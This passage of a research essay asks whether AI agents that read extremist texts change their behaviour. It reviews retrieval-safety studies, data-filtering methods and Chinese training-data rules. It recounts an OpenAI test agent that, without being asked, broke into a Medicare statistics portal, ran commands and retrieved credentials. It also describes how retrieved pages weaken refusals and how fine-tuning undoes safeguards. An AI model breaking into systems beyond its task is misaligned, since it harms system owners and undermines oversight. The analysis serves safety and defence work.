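One fear about this project is that the agent will take on the views in the manifestos and act on them. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The agent can reach the text.
2. Reading the text alters the agent's output.
3. The change follows the text's message.
4. The change carries over into the agent's actions.
5. The change outlasts the session.

A single harmful answer requires only the first two. A lasting conversion to a terrorist's cause requires all five.

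### The Medicare portal

Much hazardous material is on the open web. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, used ordinary search engines to collect 1,405 pages related to 320 harmful requests, ranging from pages that oppose the harmful behaviour to pages that directly enable it. Agents may also look for such pages without being told to search. When given only the harmful requests, ten of eleven models started a search in response to at least 5% of them, and six did so for at least 26.7%.

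Access limits don't always keep an agent out of non-public files either. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. OpenAI expected the model to use published statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

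According to OpenAI's account, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model then ran commands on the portal's server, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

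This is strong evidence for the first premise, because the agent got past an access limit although nobody had asked it to. It is not evidence that reading changed the agent's values. The agent's goal came from the research task, and it broke in before it could read the non-public files, so their content cannot have been its reason.

Text can also give an agent the means to do something it was already trying to do, which can make it more dangerous without changing its displayed values. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model examined technical information and source code during the incident. At the Victorian Department of Health, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key for a reporting system and retrieved survey statistics.

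The boundary between public and restricted material can also be unclear. OpenAI said it was unsure how much of the Victorian information should have been accessible with the key. In New South Wales, a public crime-mapping tool sends credentials to visitors' browsers. When OpenAI's model made requests through the tool, the system returned configuration details and operational logs that its owner may not have meant to publish.

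### Retrieval lowers refusals

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested the second premise in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* by comparing models' answers without retrieval, with retrieval from Wikipedia and with retrieval from the open web. They used GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models of three to seven billion parameters. They tested for social bias with two sets of prompts and for harmful behaviour with two more. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for less stereotyped or safer answers.

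The table averages the published results for the five models. Both kinds of agent used the same software framework.

| Measure | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals on the bias prompts | 83% | 62% | 58% |
| Refusals on the harm prompts | 90% | 71% | 69% |
| Bias score | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Safety score | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Access to Wikipedia accounts for nearly all of the decline in refusals. The open web reduced refusals by only a few more points, and average bias and safety scores were about the same for both sources. This suggests that agents don't simply absorb prejudice from what they read, because a moderated encyclopedia should then have done much less damage than the open web.

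Yu and colleagues also varied how much the agent read, using Llama 3.2 3B with Wikipedia. A single search that returned one document caused most of the decline in safety, and four rounds of searching with ten documents each made little further difference. Improving the search so that it found the right documents about three times as often did not restore the model's safety.

Yu and colleagues compared ordinary open-weight models using retrieval with copies from which other developers had removed the internal mechanism for refusing. The results are less alarming than the paper's abstract suggests. On one set of bias prompts, the ordinary Llama model refused 50% of the time with Wikipedia and 46% with the open web, while the altered copy without retrieval refused 74% of the time. On the harm prompts, however, the altered copies usually refused least, so retrieval weakened safety training but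 generally did not cancel it on harmful requests.

Retrieval also raised Llama's average accuracy score on questions about Wikipedia content from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5. On 250 harmless prompts, web access made no statistically significant difference to its safety score. This result is reassuring for the historian, whose question is harmless, but the test used one small model and did not involve manifestos.

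The experiment has no condition in which the agent retrieved an irrelevant page. The agents also had instructions to search and use what they found. Yu and colleagues suggest that these instructions, or the retrieved text, may lead a model to focus on completing a task instead of judging whether it should, but their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

### When warnings raise compliance

A May 2026 study by Nawal and colleagues includes the missing control. They gave eight open-weight models the 320 harmful requests, with and without instructions to read a particular page first. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance, and its scores agreed well with those of human raters on a sample of 400 answers. The researchers also rated how strongly each page opposed or enabled the behaviour.

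| What the agent read | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated subject | 1.72 |
| A relevant page that opposes the behaviour | 2.25 |
| A relevant neutral page | 2.71 |
| A relevant page that directly enables the behaviour | 2.91 |

Relevant pages raised the score even when they consisted of warnings, disclaimers or counterarguments, which Nawal and colleagues call the Safe Source Paradox. Unrelated pages did not raise it, so neither the extra text nor the instruction to fetch a page can explain the increase.

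The headline figure of 25% is the relative increase in the score, from 1.80 to 2.25. It does not mean that 25 more requests per hundred succeeded. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If a refusal counted as 0 instead of 1, the same 0.45 increase would be 56%. The score rose in seven of the eight models, and the increase was statistically reliable in five.

The effect also appeared in six closed or larger commercial models, but it was often tiny. Scores for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet rose by 0.07 to 0.09 points after the models read warnings, while scores for two Gemini Flash models rose by 0.39 and 0.61. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the experiment is better evidence about how retrieval can weaken safety training than about how often the newest agents fail.

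These agents refused less often after reading warnings, which counts against the idea that agents simply adopt what they read. An agent that adopted a warning's position should refuse more often. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote a detailed one after reading a guide for fire wardens that covered only evacuation and reporting incidents.

Nawal and colleagues think that a page about a dangerous subject activates related knowledge the model acquired in training. Two further results support this. The models' answers often included harmful details that were not in the pages. The models also went back to refusing when the researchers masked words specific to the subject, even though the text opposing the behaviour remained.

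The page's message still made a difference. The researchers describe the increase over the no-page score with an equation:

increase = α + βB + γs

α is the effect of a relevant page. B is 1 if the agent fetches the page in response to the harmful request, and 0 if it fetched the page beforehand for an innocent purpose. s runs from 0 for a page that opposes the behaviour to 1 for one that enables it. The published averages give about 0.22 for β and 0.66 for γ, which leaves about 0.23 for α. A warning (s = 0) fetched in response to the request therefore adds 0.23 + 0.22 = 0.45 points, and an enabling page (s = 1) adds another 0.66.

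That 0.66 need not come from persuasion, because an enabling page also contains information that the agent can use in its answer. The pages also differed in length, source and other respects. For harmful requests, the third premise is therefore at best partly true. It has more support for political opinions, since how GPT-5's answers changed after it read a political book depended heavily on the book. Neither retrieval study tested whether an agent that reads a terrorist's manifesto becomes more sympathetic to the terrorist.

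Both studies found the increased risk when someone made a harmful or biased request, and the historian's question about literary borrowing is neither. But if another person used the same session to ask for help with an attack, the manifestos in the context might make the agent more likely to comply. A police handbook on preventing attacks might have the same effect.

### Actions and later sessions

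There is less evidence for the fourth premise. Yu and colleagues repeated their tests with agents that could also run code and manage files, and found similar or larger declines in safety. Those tests began with a user's request, so they do not show that an agent would pursue an author's cause on its own. Geng and colleagues found that reading political books changed models' tool choices, but much of that change looked like ordinary instability.

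The Medicare agent shows that an agent can take serious actions nobody requested, but it did so while trying to answer a question it had been assigned. To test whether reading manifestos changes what an agent does, researchers could give the manifestos to one copy of an agent and court judgments about the same attacks to another. Both copies would then, as a new task, moderate the same online forum. If the first copy left up posts praising political violence more often than the second, the manifestos' content would have affected its actions.

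As for the fifth premise, reading can affect a later session only through saved notes or files, but the effect can persist within a session. When Nawal and colleagues inserted a harmless exchange between fetching a page and making the harmful request, the average score fell slightly. A second exchange did not lower it further. An operator therefore can't rely on a few turns of ordinary conversation to clear the effect.

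Training is an exception, because it changes the weights. If an agent gets an answer by breaking into a portal and a training run rewards that answer, the reward may make the agent more likely to break into other portals, whatever the stolen files contained.

### Approved sources and least privilege

An operator can restrict an agent to a list of approved sources. For example, the operators of GovGPT, New Zealand's government assistant, index a defined set of public websites and let it retrieve only from those, according to the *GovGPT FAQs*.

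Yu and colleagues' experiment partly tests the use of an approved list, because its Wikipedia agents could consult only one reputable source. Their refusal rate fell almost as much as that of agents with access to the whole web. An approved list can keep an agent away from manifestos or illegal files, but it does not stop the agent from refusing less often after it retrieves respectable pages.

A list of approved websites might not have prevented the Medicare incident either. A government statistics portal is an obvious source for a question about medicine spending, and the agent misused it once there. For the historian, a general list would probably exclude the manifestos. A list made for the project would work better, but the historian would have to extend it whenever a manifesto cited an unfamiliar text.

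Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The historian's agent could have read-only access to one archive, with no ability to run commands on other computers or use credentials it finds. Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because the Medicare agent continued after the portal refused its requests.

Neither retrieval study tested least privilege. OpenAI says it has added network restrictions since the Medicare incident, but that doesn't show how well they work. Least privilege suits confidential files because it limits what an agent can do even if its aims are harmless. It hinders the historian little when the documents are in one collection, and more when the agent has to log in to many archives or use search forms that a simple page reader cannot handle.

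### Screening and summaries

Screening software checks a document before the agent reads it. For known illegal images, a service can use hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known fingerprints. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* says the company uses hash-matching, blocklists and content classifiers. Hash-matching doesn't require judging what a file means, but it only finds files that match the list.

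Text is harder to classify. Nawal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on their pages. It flagged 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled harmful behaviour and 18.8% of those that opposed it. An operator who relied on it would therefore admit most of the enabling pages and block nearly a fifth of the opposing ones.

The classifier did much better when it saw the request together with the page, stopping 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. But when the request was a neutral one to summarise the same harmful pages, it stopped only 35.0%. A historian might make a similar request. If manifestos produced a similar rate, the screen would block about a third of the historian's requests, and a malicious user who asked for a summary would get past it about two thirds of the time.

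Operators can also screen the agent's answers. After Llama Guard filtered the answers, 5.1% of those from agents with retrieval still counted as harmful, compared with 3.6% of those from agents without it. The filter also had a false-positive rate of 21% to 25%, which could seriously hinder research on violence, where accurate answers often have to quote or describe it.

Another option is to change how the page reaches the agent. Nawal and colleagues tried replacing pages with summaries, supplying only the passages most relevant to the request, and fetching the page before the harmful request arrived. These figures come from separate runs, so small differences between them mean little.

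| What the agent received | Increase in harm score over no page |
|---|---|
| Full page, fetched for the harmful request | 0.86 |
| Passages most relevant to the request | 0.88 |
| Summary of the page | 0.58 |
| Full page, fetched beforehand | 0.64 |

Summaries helped somewhat, but they kept the page's subject, which probably weakened the refusals. They also work poorly for the historian, because they lose the phrases that show one author drew on another. Fetching the page beforehand keeps the full text and did not reduce the models' accuracy on a set of trivia questions, but it made one commercial model, DeepSeek-V3, more likely to comply with harmful requests.

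These measures do not remove knowledge from the model's weights. If a warning page leads the model to produce dangerous details it learned in training, filtering the page cannot remove those details from the model. A developer would have to act before or during training instead.

### Labels, logs and memory

A source label tells the agent where a text came from and how to treat it, for example as propaganda for analysis. Labels hardly hinder legitimate research, and the historian would want them anyway. Neither study tested them directly. The closest test is Yu and colleagues' safety prompt, which told agents to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answers afterwards. Averaged over the five models and all four sets of prompts, it raised the open-web agents' refusal rate from 63% to 72%, still below the 87% without retrieval. Since pages full of warnings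 raised compliance with harmful requests, a label that warns the agent about a text may also do little to prevent it.

Logs of what an agent opened and did cannot prevent the first violation, but careful review of them can reveal it. OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. In that email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

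Real-time monitoring can shorten the delay. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that an alarm now sounds if a model under test interacts with the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had allowed the company to report another improper access to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. The first email about the Medicare break-in came twelve weeks after it happened, but the 48-hour figure is the company's own account of a single case.

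Testers can also use logs to check how an agent reached its answer. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, argues that tests should examine agents' methods as well as whether they complete their tasks. If a test scored only the final figure for spending on skin medicines, an agent that had stolen the figure could get full marks. But complete logs reduce the historian's privacy, since they show which extremist texts a researcher read and may reveal confidential archive material.

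A memory reset deletes what an agent has saved and starts its next session with an empty context. If the reset also covers files the agent wrote elsewhere, it removes the main route by which reading could affect later sessions. Neither retrieval study measured the effect of a reset. A reset would also erase the agent's record of which manifestos quote which writers, which is the purpose of the project. The historian could keep that record separately and give the next session only the list of matching quotations, after checking the list for conclusions that came from a manifesto's author.

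## Removing harmful texts from training data

An operator can keep an agent away from a document, but the agent's model may have already learned the same material during pretraining. Data filtering addresses this by removing or masking chosen text before training. Several AI companies say they filter out harmful content, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it measured the result. The paper, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, reports one of the largest open tests of the method.

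### A filtering pipeline

The study's pipeline has five steps:

1. The developer, or a law, defines the target. O'Brien and colleagues chose proxy knowledge, meaning biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They had 24,453 research papers as examples of it and 66,360 papers on general biology for contrast.
2. A blocklist makes a cheap first selection. A language model extracted technical terms from the example papers, which produced a list of 6,178. Any document with at least two of the terms goes on to the next step, and all other documents stay in the corpus.
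3. A classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples, reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it contains the target. The training examples included papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because the web contains the same knowledge in many forms.
4. The developer removes the documents that score above a chosen threshold and fills the gap with other text, so that the filtered model gets just as much training.
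5. The developer trains a model from scratch on what remains, then tests its knowledge of the target and its general abilities.

Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The fifth step requires the most computation because it is a complete pretraining run.

### Rare targets and false alarms

An invented example shows why filters remove so much harmless text. Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents, and one in a thousand contains the target. The blocklist flags 98% of the target documents and 8% of the others. The classifier flags 95% of the target documents that reach it and 5% of the others that do.

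| Stage | Target documents | Harmless documents |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Flagged by the blocklist | 9,800 | 799,200 |
| Flagged by the classifier as well | 9,310 | 39,960 |

The developer would remove 49,270 documents, and 81% of them would be false alarms. Harmless documents so outnumber the targets that even a 5% error rate produces more false alarms than there are targets. If the developer used only the classifier, 98% of the removed documents would be false alarms. A real classifier might do worse than in this example, because many of the harmless documents that reach it cover ordinary biology and medicine, and resemble the targets.

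On one of O'Brien and colleagues' test sets, 44% of the documents that the blocklist flagged were real targets. But about 36% of that set were targets, far more than one would expect on the web, so false alarms probably made up a much larger share of the documents flagged in the real corpus.

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier will then miss more of the texts it is meant to catch. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. They set the threshold at 0.0105, so a score equivalent to a probability of just over 1% was enough to remove a document. This removed 4.96% of their midtraining documents, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5.

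### Models trained on filtered text

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of pretraining text and 50 billion of midtraining text. The "strong" filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The "weak" filter was the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining.

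They measured proxy knowledge with a public multiple-choice test that has a serious flaw. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

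| Training data | Proxy knowledge, options shown | Proxy knowledge, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |

Both filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden, but still scored 9 and 10 points above chance when the options were shown, perhaps because the remaining questions still contain clues. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

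A separate test by Anthropic found a smaller effect. Filtering lowered a model's score on harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, which Anthropic describes as a 33% reduction. The percentage refers to the part of the score above chance:

reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed 50% of the proxy knowledge when the options were visible and 84% when they were hidden. The two studies used different tests and models, so the comparison is rough.

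### Resistance to later training

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards by training it further. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this attack by fine-tuning their models on the 24,453 example papers from the first step of the pipeline, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards.

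One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a chosen subject. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but further training quickly undid it, even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. The same fine-tuning did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, while filtering had largely prevented the models from learning it.

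The attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could train for longer. They think getting the data would be harder. The public test and its collections of papers cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be more difficult to assemble. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

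The researchers also tried to improve on removal by adding machine-written papers with false biology to the midtraining data. This did not clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. They suspect that these papers still taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better.

### When the missing page is in the context

A filtered model can still use the missing information when it is given the relevant text. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the target set. Models saw only the question in the closed-book version, and also saw the abstract, which contained the answer, in the open-book version. The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

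For an agent with web access, filtering therefore offers little protection against facts that a search can find. The agent's operator would also need to limit which pages it can open. Circuit breaking helped partly, since filtered models with this safeguard often failed to answer even when given the abstract. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

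The researchers deliberately made the open-book test easy by asking for questions that a non-expert could answer immediately given the abstract. The test shows that a filtered model can find a fact on a page, but not that it could plan an experiment from several papers in a field it had never studied.

O'Brien and colleagues also observe that when dangerous information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model. This is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can search for hours and combine what it finds. Filtering may still help, because the agents in Nawal and colleagues' experiments often gave harmful details that they had probably learned in training. A filtered model would have fewer such details to add, although neither study tested this.

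A company that keeps its model's weights private could even benefit from the limitation. It could train one filtered model, then connect it to a database of dual-use research only for users it trusts. Dual-use research, such as work on how a virus enters human cells, can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filters that work on whole documents either keep some unwanted text or discard some useful text. For example, a long travel article with one paragraph on treating malaria is either kept with that paragraph or removed entirely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that works on individual tokens. Because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while keeping knowledge of biology.

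The researchers needed to label every token as medical or non-medical. They derived the first labels from an existing model's activations, where they identified 600 patterns associated with medicine. They then used these labels to train a much smaller classifier that reads the text on both sides of a token. It needs this context because a word like "virus" may refer to an infection or a computer program.

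They compared two ways of using the labels. In the first, called loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. The loss becomes

L(θ) = −Σ m_t log P_θ(x_t | x_<t)

where m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the second, called removal, they also replace each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

Using models with 521 million weights, Rathi and Radford varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, the token filter reduced biology ability less than the document filter did, even though the document classifier was more accurate at its task than the token classifier was at its own.

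The advantage grew with the size of the model. Rathi and Radford express it as how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, document filtering was equivalent to training with about a thirtieth of the computation, and token removal was equivalent to training with less than a seven-thousandth. The second figure is less certain because their models covered only about a hundredfold range of computation, so a factor of 7,000 seems to require extending the trend below the smallest model they trained.

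On two medical examinations, the filtered models of this size scored near chance. When asked about bone cysts, one token-filtered model answered that they were a type of bacteria. The token filter slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities. An attacker fine-tuning on medical text needed 13 times as many tokens to restore medical ability in a model trained with token removal as in one treated with RMU, an established method for removing knowledge from a trained model.

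A developer will also want the model to refuse questions about the missing subject instead of inventing answers. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused both kinds at nearly the same rate. Rathi and Radford think the token-removal model could learn a simple rule to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. But the same unfamiliarity made filtered models poor at telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily have such a model refuse questions about infectious disease but answer questions about neurology.

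Token filtering depends heavily on accurate labels. When researchers deliberately added labeling errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. Removing far more text could compensate for a weak classifier, but it also made the models worse in general.

### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering withholds the same knowledge from every user of a model, including a virologist who needs it for vaccine research. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but that would multiply the cost. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get several versions of a model from one training run. Most of the team works at AE Studio, and two members are at Anthropic.

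The GRAM method adds a separate module of weights to the model for each category of dual-use knowledge. When the model trains on a virology paper, only the virology module changes. The developer can later switch that module off for the public and leave it on for an approved laboratory.

The team first tried this on children's stories with a model of 26 million weights. According to their Alignment Forum post *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, switching off a story topic had a similar effect to training a new model without stories on that topic. They then trained a model of 800 million weights on general text and code, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. By switching modules on and off, they could match the performance of five separately filtered models. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, each of which would otherwise need its own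 pretraining run.

LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights, also confined the dual-use knowledge in this experiment, so GRAM's success is not evidence that only GRAM can isolate knowledge. Roland and colleagues report that GRAM worked in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, which are still small. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it has not used the method in any of its products and may never do so.

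GRAM still needs a good classifier, since a developer has to decide which text should train which module. A model with a module switched off should also share the main weakness of a filtered model, which is that it can use the missing facts when someone supplies them. A developer who publishes the weights would have to leave out the sensitive modules, because otherwise anyone could switch them on.

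### The case for keeping some toxic text

The strongest evidence against filtering concerns offensive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. 4chan's share ranged from 0% to 25% across the versions. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes.

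The table compares the version trained without 4chan text with the version whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
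| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak activation steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong activation steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but it made every treatment work better. The most impressive result, a toxicity score of 2.63, came with a large loss of general ability. Weak steering is better evidence for Li and colleagues' view because, with 4chan data, it produced less toxicity than strong steering did with clean data and reduced general ability much less. The gain from supervised fine-tuning was small, and the benefit of adding more 4chan text shrank beyond 10%.

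Li and colleagues explain this in terms of how a model stores concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j other than i

Here v_i and v_j are directions of length 1. If the directions for toxicity and slang have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units away from slang. In a very small artificial model, a concept became less entangled as it appeared more often in the training data. Simple classifiers could also detect toxicity slightly better from the activations of the models trained with 4chan text, which fits the explanation.

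Because the experiment fixed the amount of clean text, the models with 4chan data also trained on more text in total. A control that replaced the 4chan data with the same amount of polite forum discussion would show whether the abuse itself helped or whether more text, or more informal text, was enough.

### Rewriting instead of removing

A developer can also keep an unsafe document and change what the model learns from it. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, argue that a model trained only on safe text never learns how to respond to the unsafe text it will encounter in conversations and on web pages. They leave the start of an unsafe document unchanged and have a stronger model rewrite the next 128 tokens so that the text continues safely. A judge model then scores the original ending, the rewrite and attempts by the model being trained. In a model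 of 1.4 billion weights that had already finished pretraining, further training with this method improved safety by 18.5% relative to ordinary further training. This result doesn't separate the effect of the rewrites from that of the judge's rewards.

SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, was trained on documents that its developers had completely rewritten. They put moderately unsafe pages into a safer context and turned the worst ones into refusals or educational articles. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Native Safety Travel?* that SafeLM stayed much safer after fine-tuning on mathematics than a similar model that had received only safety post-training, but was clearly weaker in general ability. They reduced this loss of ability by using SafeLM to supervise an ordinary model. That model kept much of the added safety and averaged 48.20% on general tests, compared with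 27.42% for SafeLM.

### Facts that no document states

A filter that removes every statement of a fact may still leave evidence from which a model can infer it. Suppose a developer deletes every statement of where a secret laboratory is, but three harmless documents remain, each giving the laboratory's distance from a different town as 5 kilometres. The towns' map coordinates, in kilometres, are (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 8). The first two distances narrow the location to (3, 4) or (3, −4), and the third rules out (3, −4). A blocklist for the location would flag none of these documents, because none of them contains it.

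Language models can make simple connections of this kind. The model in the Pangolin experiment, for example, answered in German only because it had combined two separate statements from its training data. Models can also learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French even though its developers trained it on English documents with only occasional French phrases.

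O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that their models did not reconstruct much of the missing biology from the remaining text. If the models had done so, they should have scored above chance with the answer options hidden. A more capable model might be able to reconstruct it. Rathi and Radford warn that large models could learn a dangerous ability from a few examples that get past a filter or that a search tool supplies. They still expect filtering to help, because a model that has to work out an answer step by step produces more text in which monitoring software can detect what it is doing.

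### Knowledge and attitudes

Filtering worked well against knowledge of biology and medicine, while Li and colleagues found that toxic text could be useful in training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because filtering suits precise facts better than general tendencies. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that has not learned it cannot state it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick up the tendency from many kinds of text. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and no experiment has yet compared removing a body of facts with removing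 an attitude from the same corpus.

The distinction is also not absolute. Filtering out writing about AI changed the values that Tice and colleagues' base models displayed, although the filter removed facts about AI as well as attitudes toward it.

Political texts can affect both what a model can recall and the views it expresses. If a developer removed every copy of a fascist tract, the model might become unable to quote it or name its author. But it might still give the same answer when asked whether courts should be able to overrule an elected government, because speeches, novels, forum posts and histories contain the same hostility to courts. The success of *Deep Ignorance* does not show that deleting the tract would change that answer, but it suggests that the model could become less useful to a historian who studies such texts, since it might no longer recognise the tract's phrases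 when a later manifesto borrows them.

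## Rules on what a model may be trained on

O'Brien and colleagues decided for themselves which biology their models should not learn. Governments have also begun to regulate training data. China has a national standard that specifies what developers should exclude, while the EU and California require developers to disclose what they used. A group of researchers has also proposed limiting who can obtain the most dangerous biological data.

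| Rule | What it does | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Excludes content | Recommended national standard, in force since 1 November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Requires disclosure | Binding since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's Assembly Bill 2013 | Requires disclosure | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Would control access | Proposal with no legal force |

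### China's 5% threshold

The Chinese rules are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public, and mainly target services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company has to check its training data in three steps:

1. Before collecting from a source, it takes a random sample. If more than 5% of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, it must not collect from that source.
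2. After collecting, it samples the data again and applies the same threshold.
3. It filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers, manual checks or other methods.

A source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, so the threshold can exclude a lot of acceptable text. Suppose a foreign newspaper's website has 10,000 articles and 600 of them count as illegal or unhealthy. At 6%, the company has to reject the whole site, including the other 9,400 articles. If only 400 articles counted, the company could filter those out and keep the other 9,600.

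An assessor can then test the filtered data. Under the standard's reference method, the assessor checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items by hand, and at least 96% have to pass. The assessor also runs software on at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that sample has to pass. Text, images, audio and video have to pass separately.

A sample of 4,000 is large enough to give a fairly reliable answer, provided the checkers agree on what counts as bad. The data passes the manual check if no more than 160 items in the sample are bad. If 5% of all the data is bad, the sample will contain about 200 bad items on average, and the data has only about a 1 in 500 chance of passing. If 3% is bad, it will almost certainly pass.

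### Terrorism and the national image

"Illegal and unhealthy" information covers 29 risks in four groups. Three are discrimination, commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and violations of individual rights such as privacy. The other is content that violates "socialist core values". This includes content that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity, but also content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the national image.

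All 29 risks count equally toward the 5%, so a terrorist's manifesto adds as much to the total as an essay that embarrasses the government. The list has no separate category for hazardous technical knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, although some of it might fall under terrorism or violence.

For judging a model's answers, the standard adds two risks, inaccurate and unreliable content in sensitive services such as medical advice, which brings the list to 31. At least 90% of the answers in a test must be free of all 31. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set of questions that it should answer. This second set must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass with a model that avoids politics. The model has to discuss the political system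 without harming the national image.

### From the 2024 document to the 2025 standard

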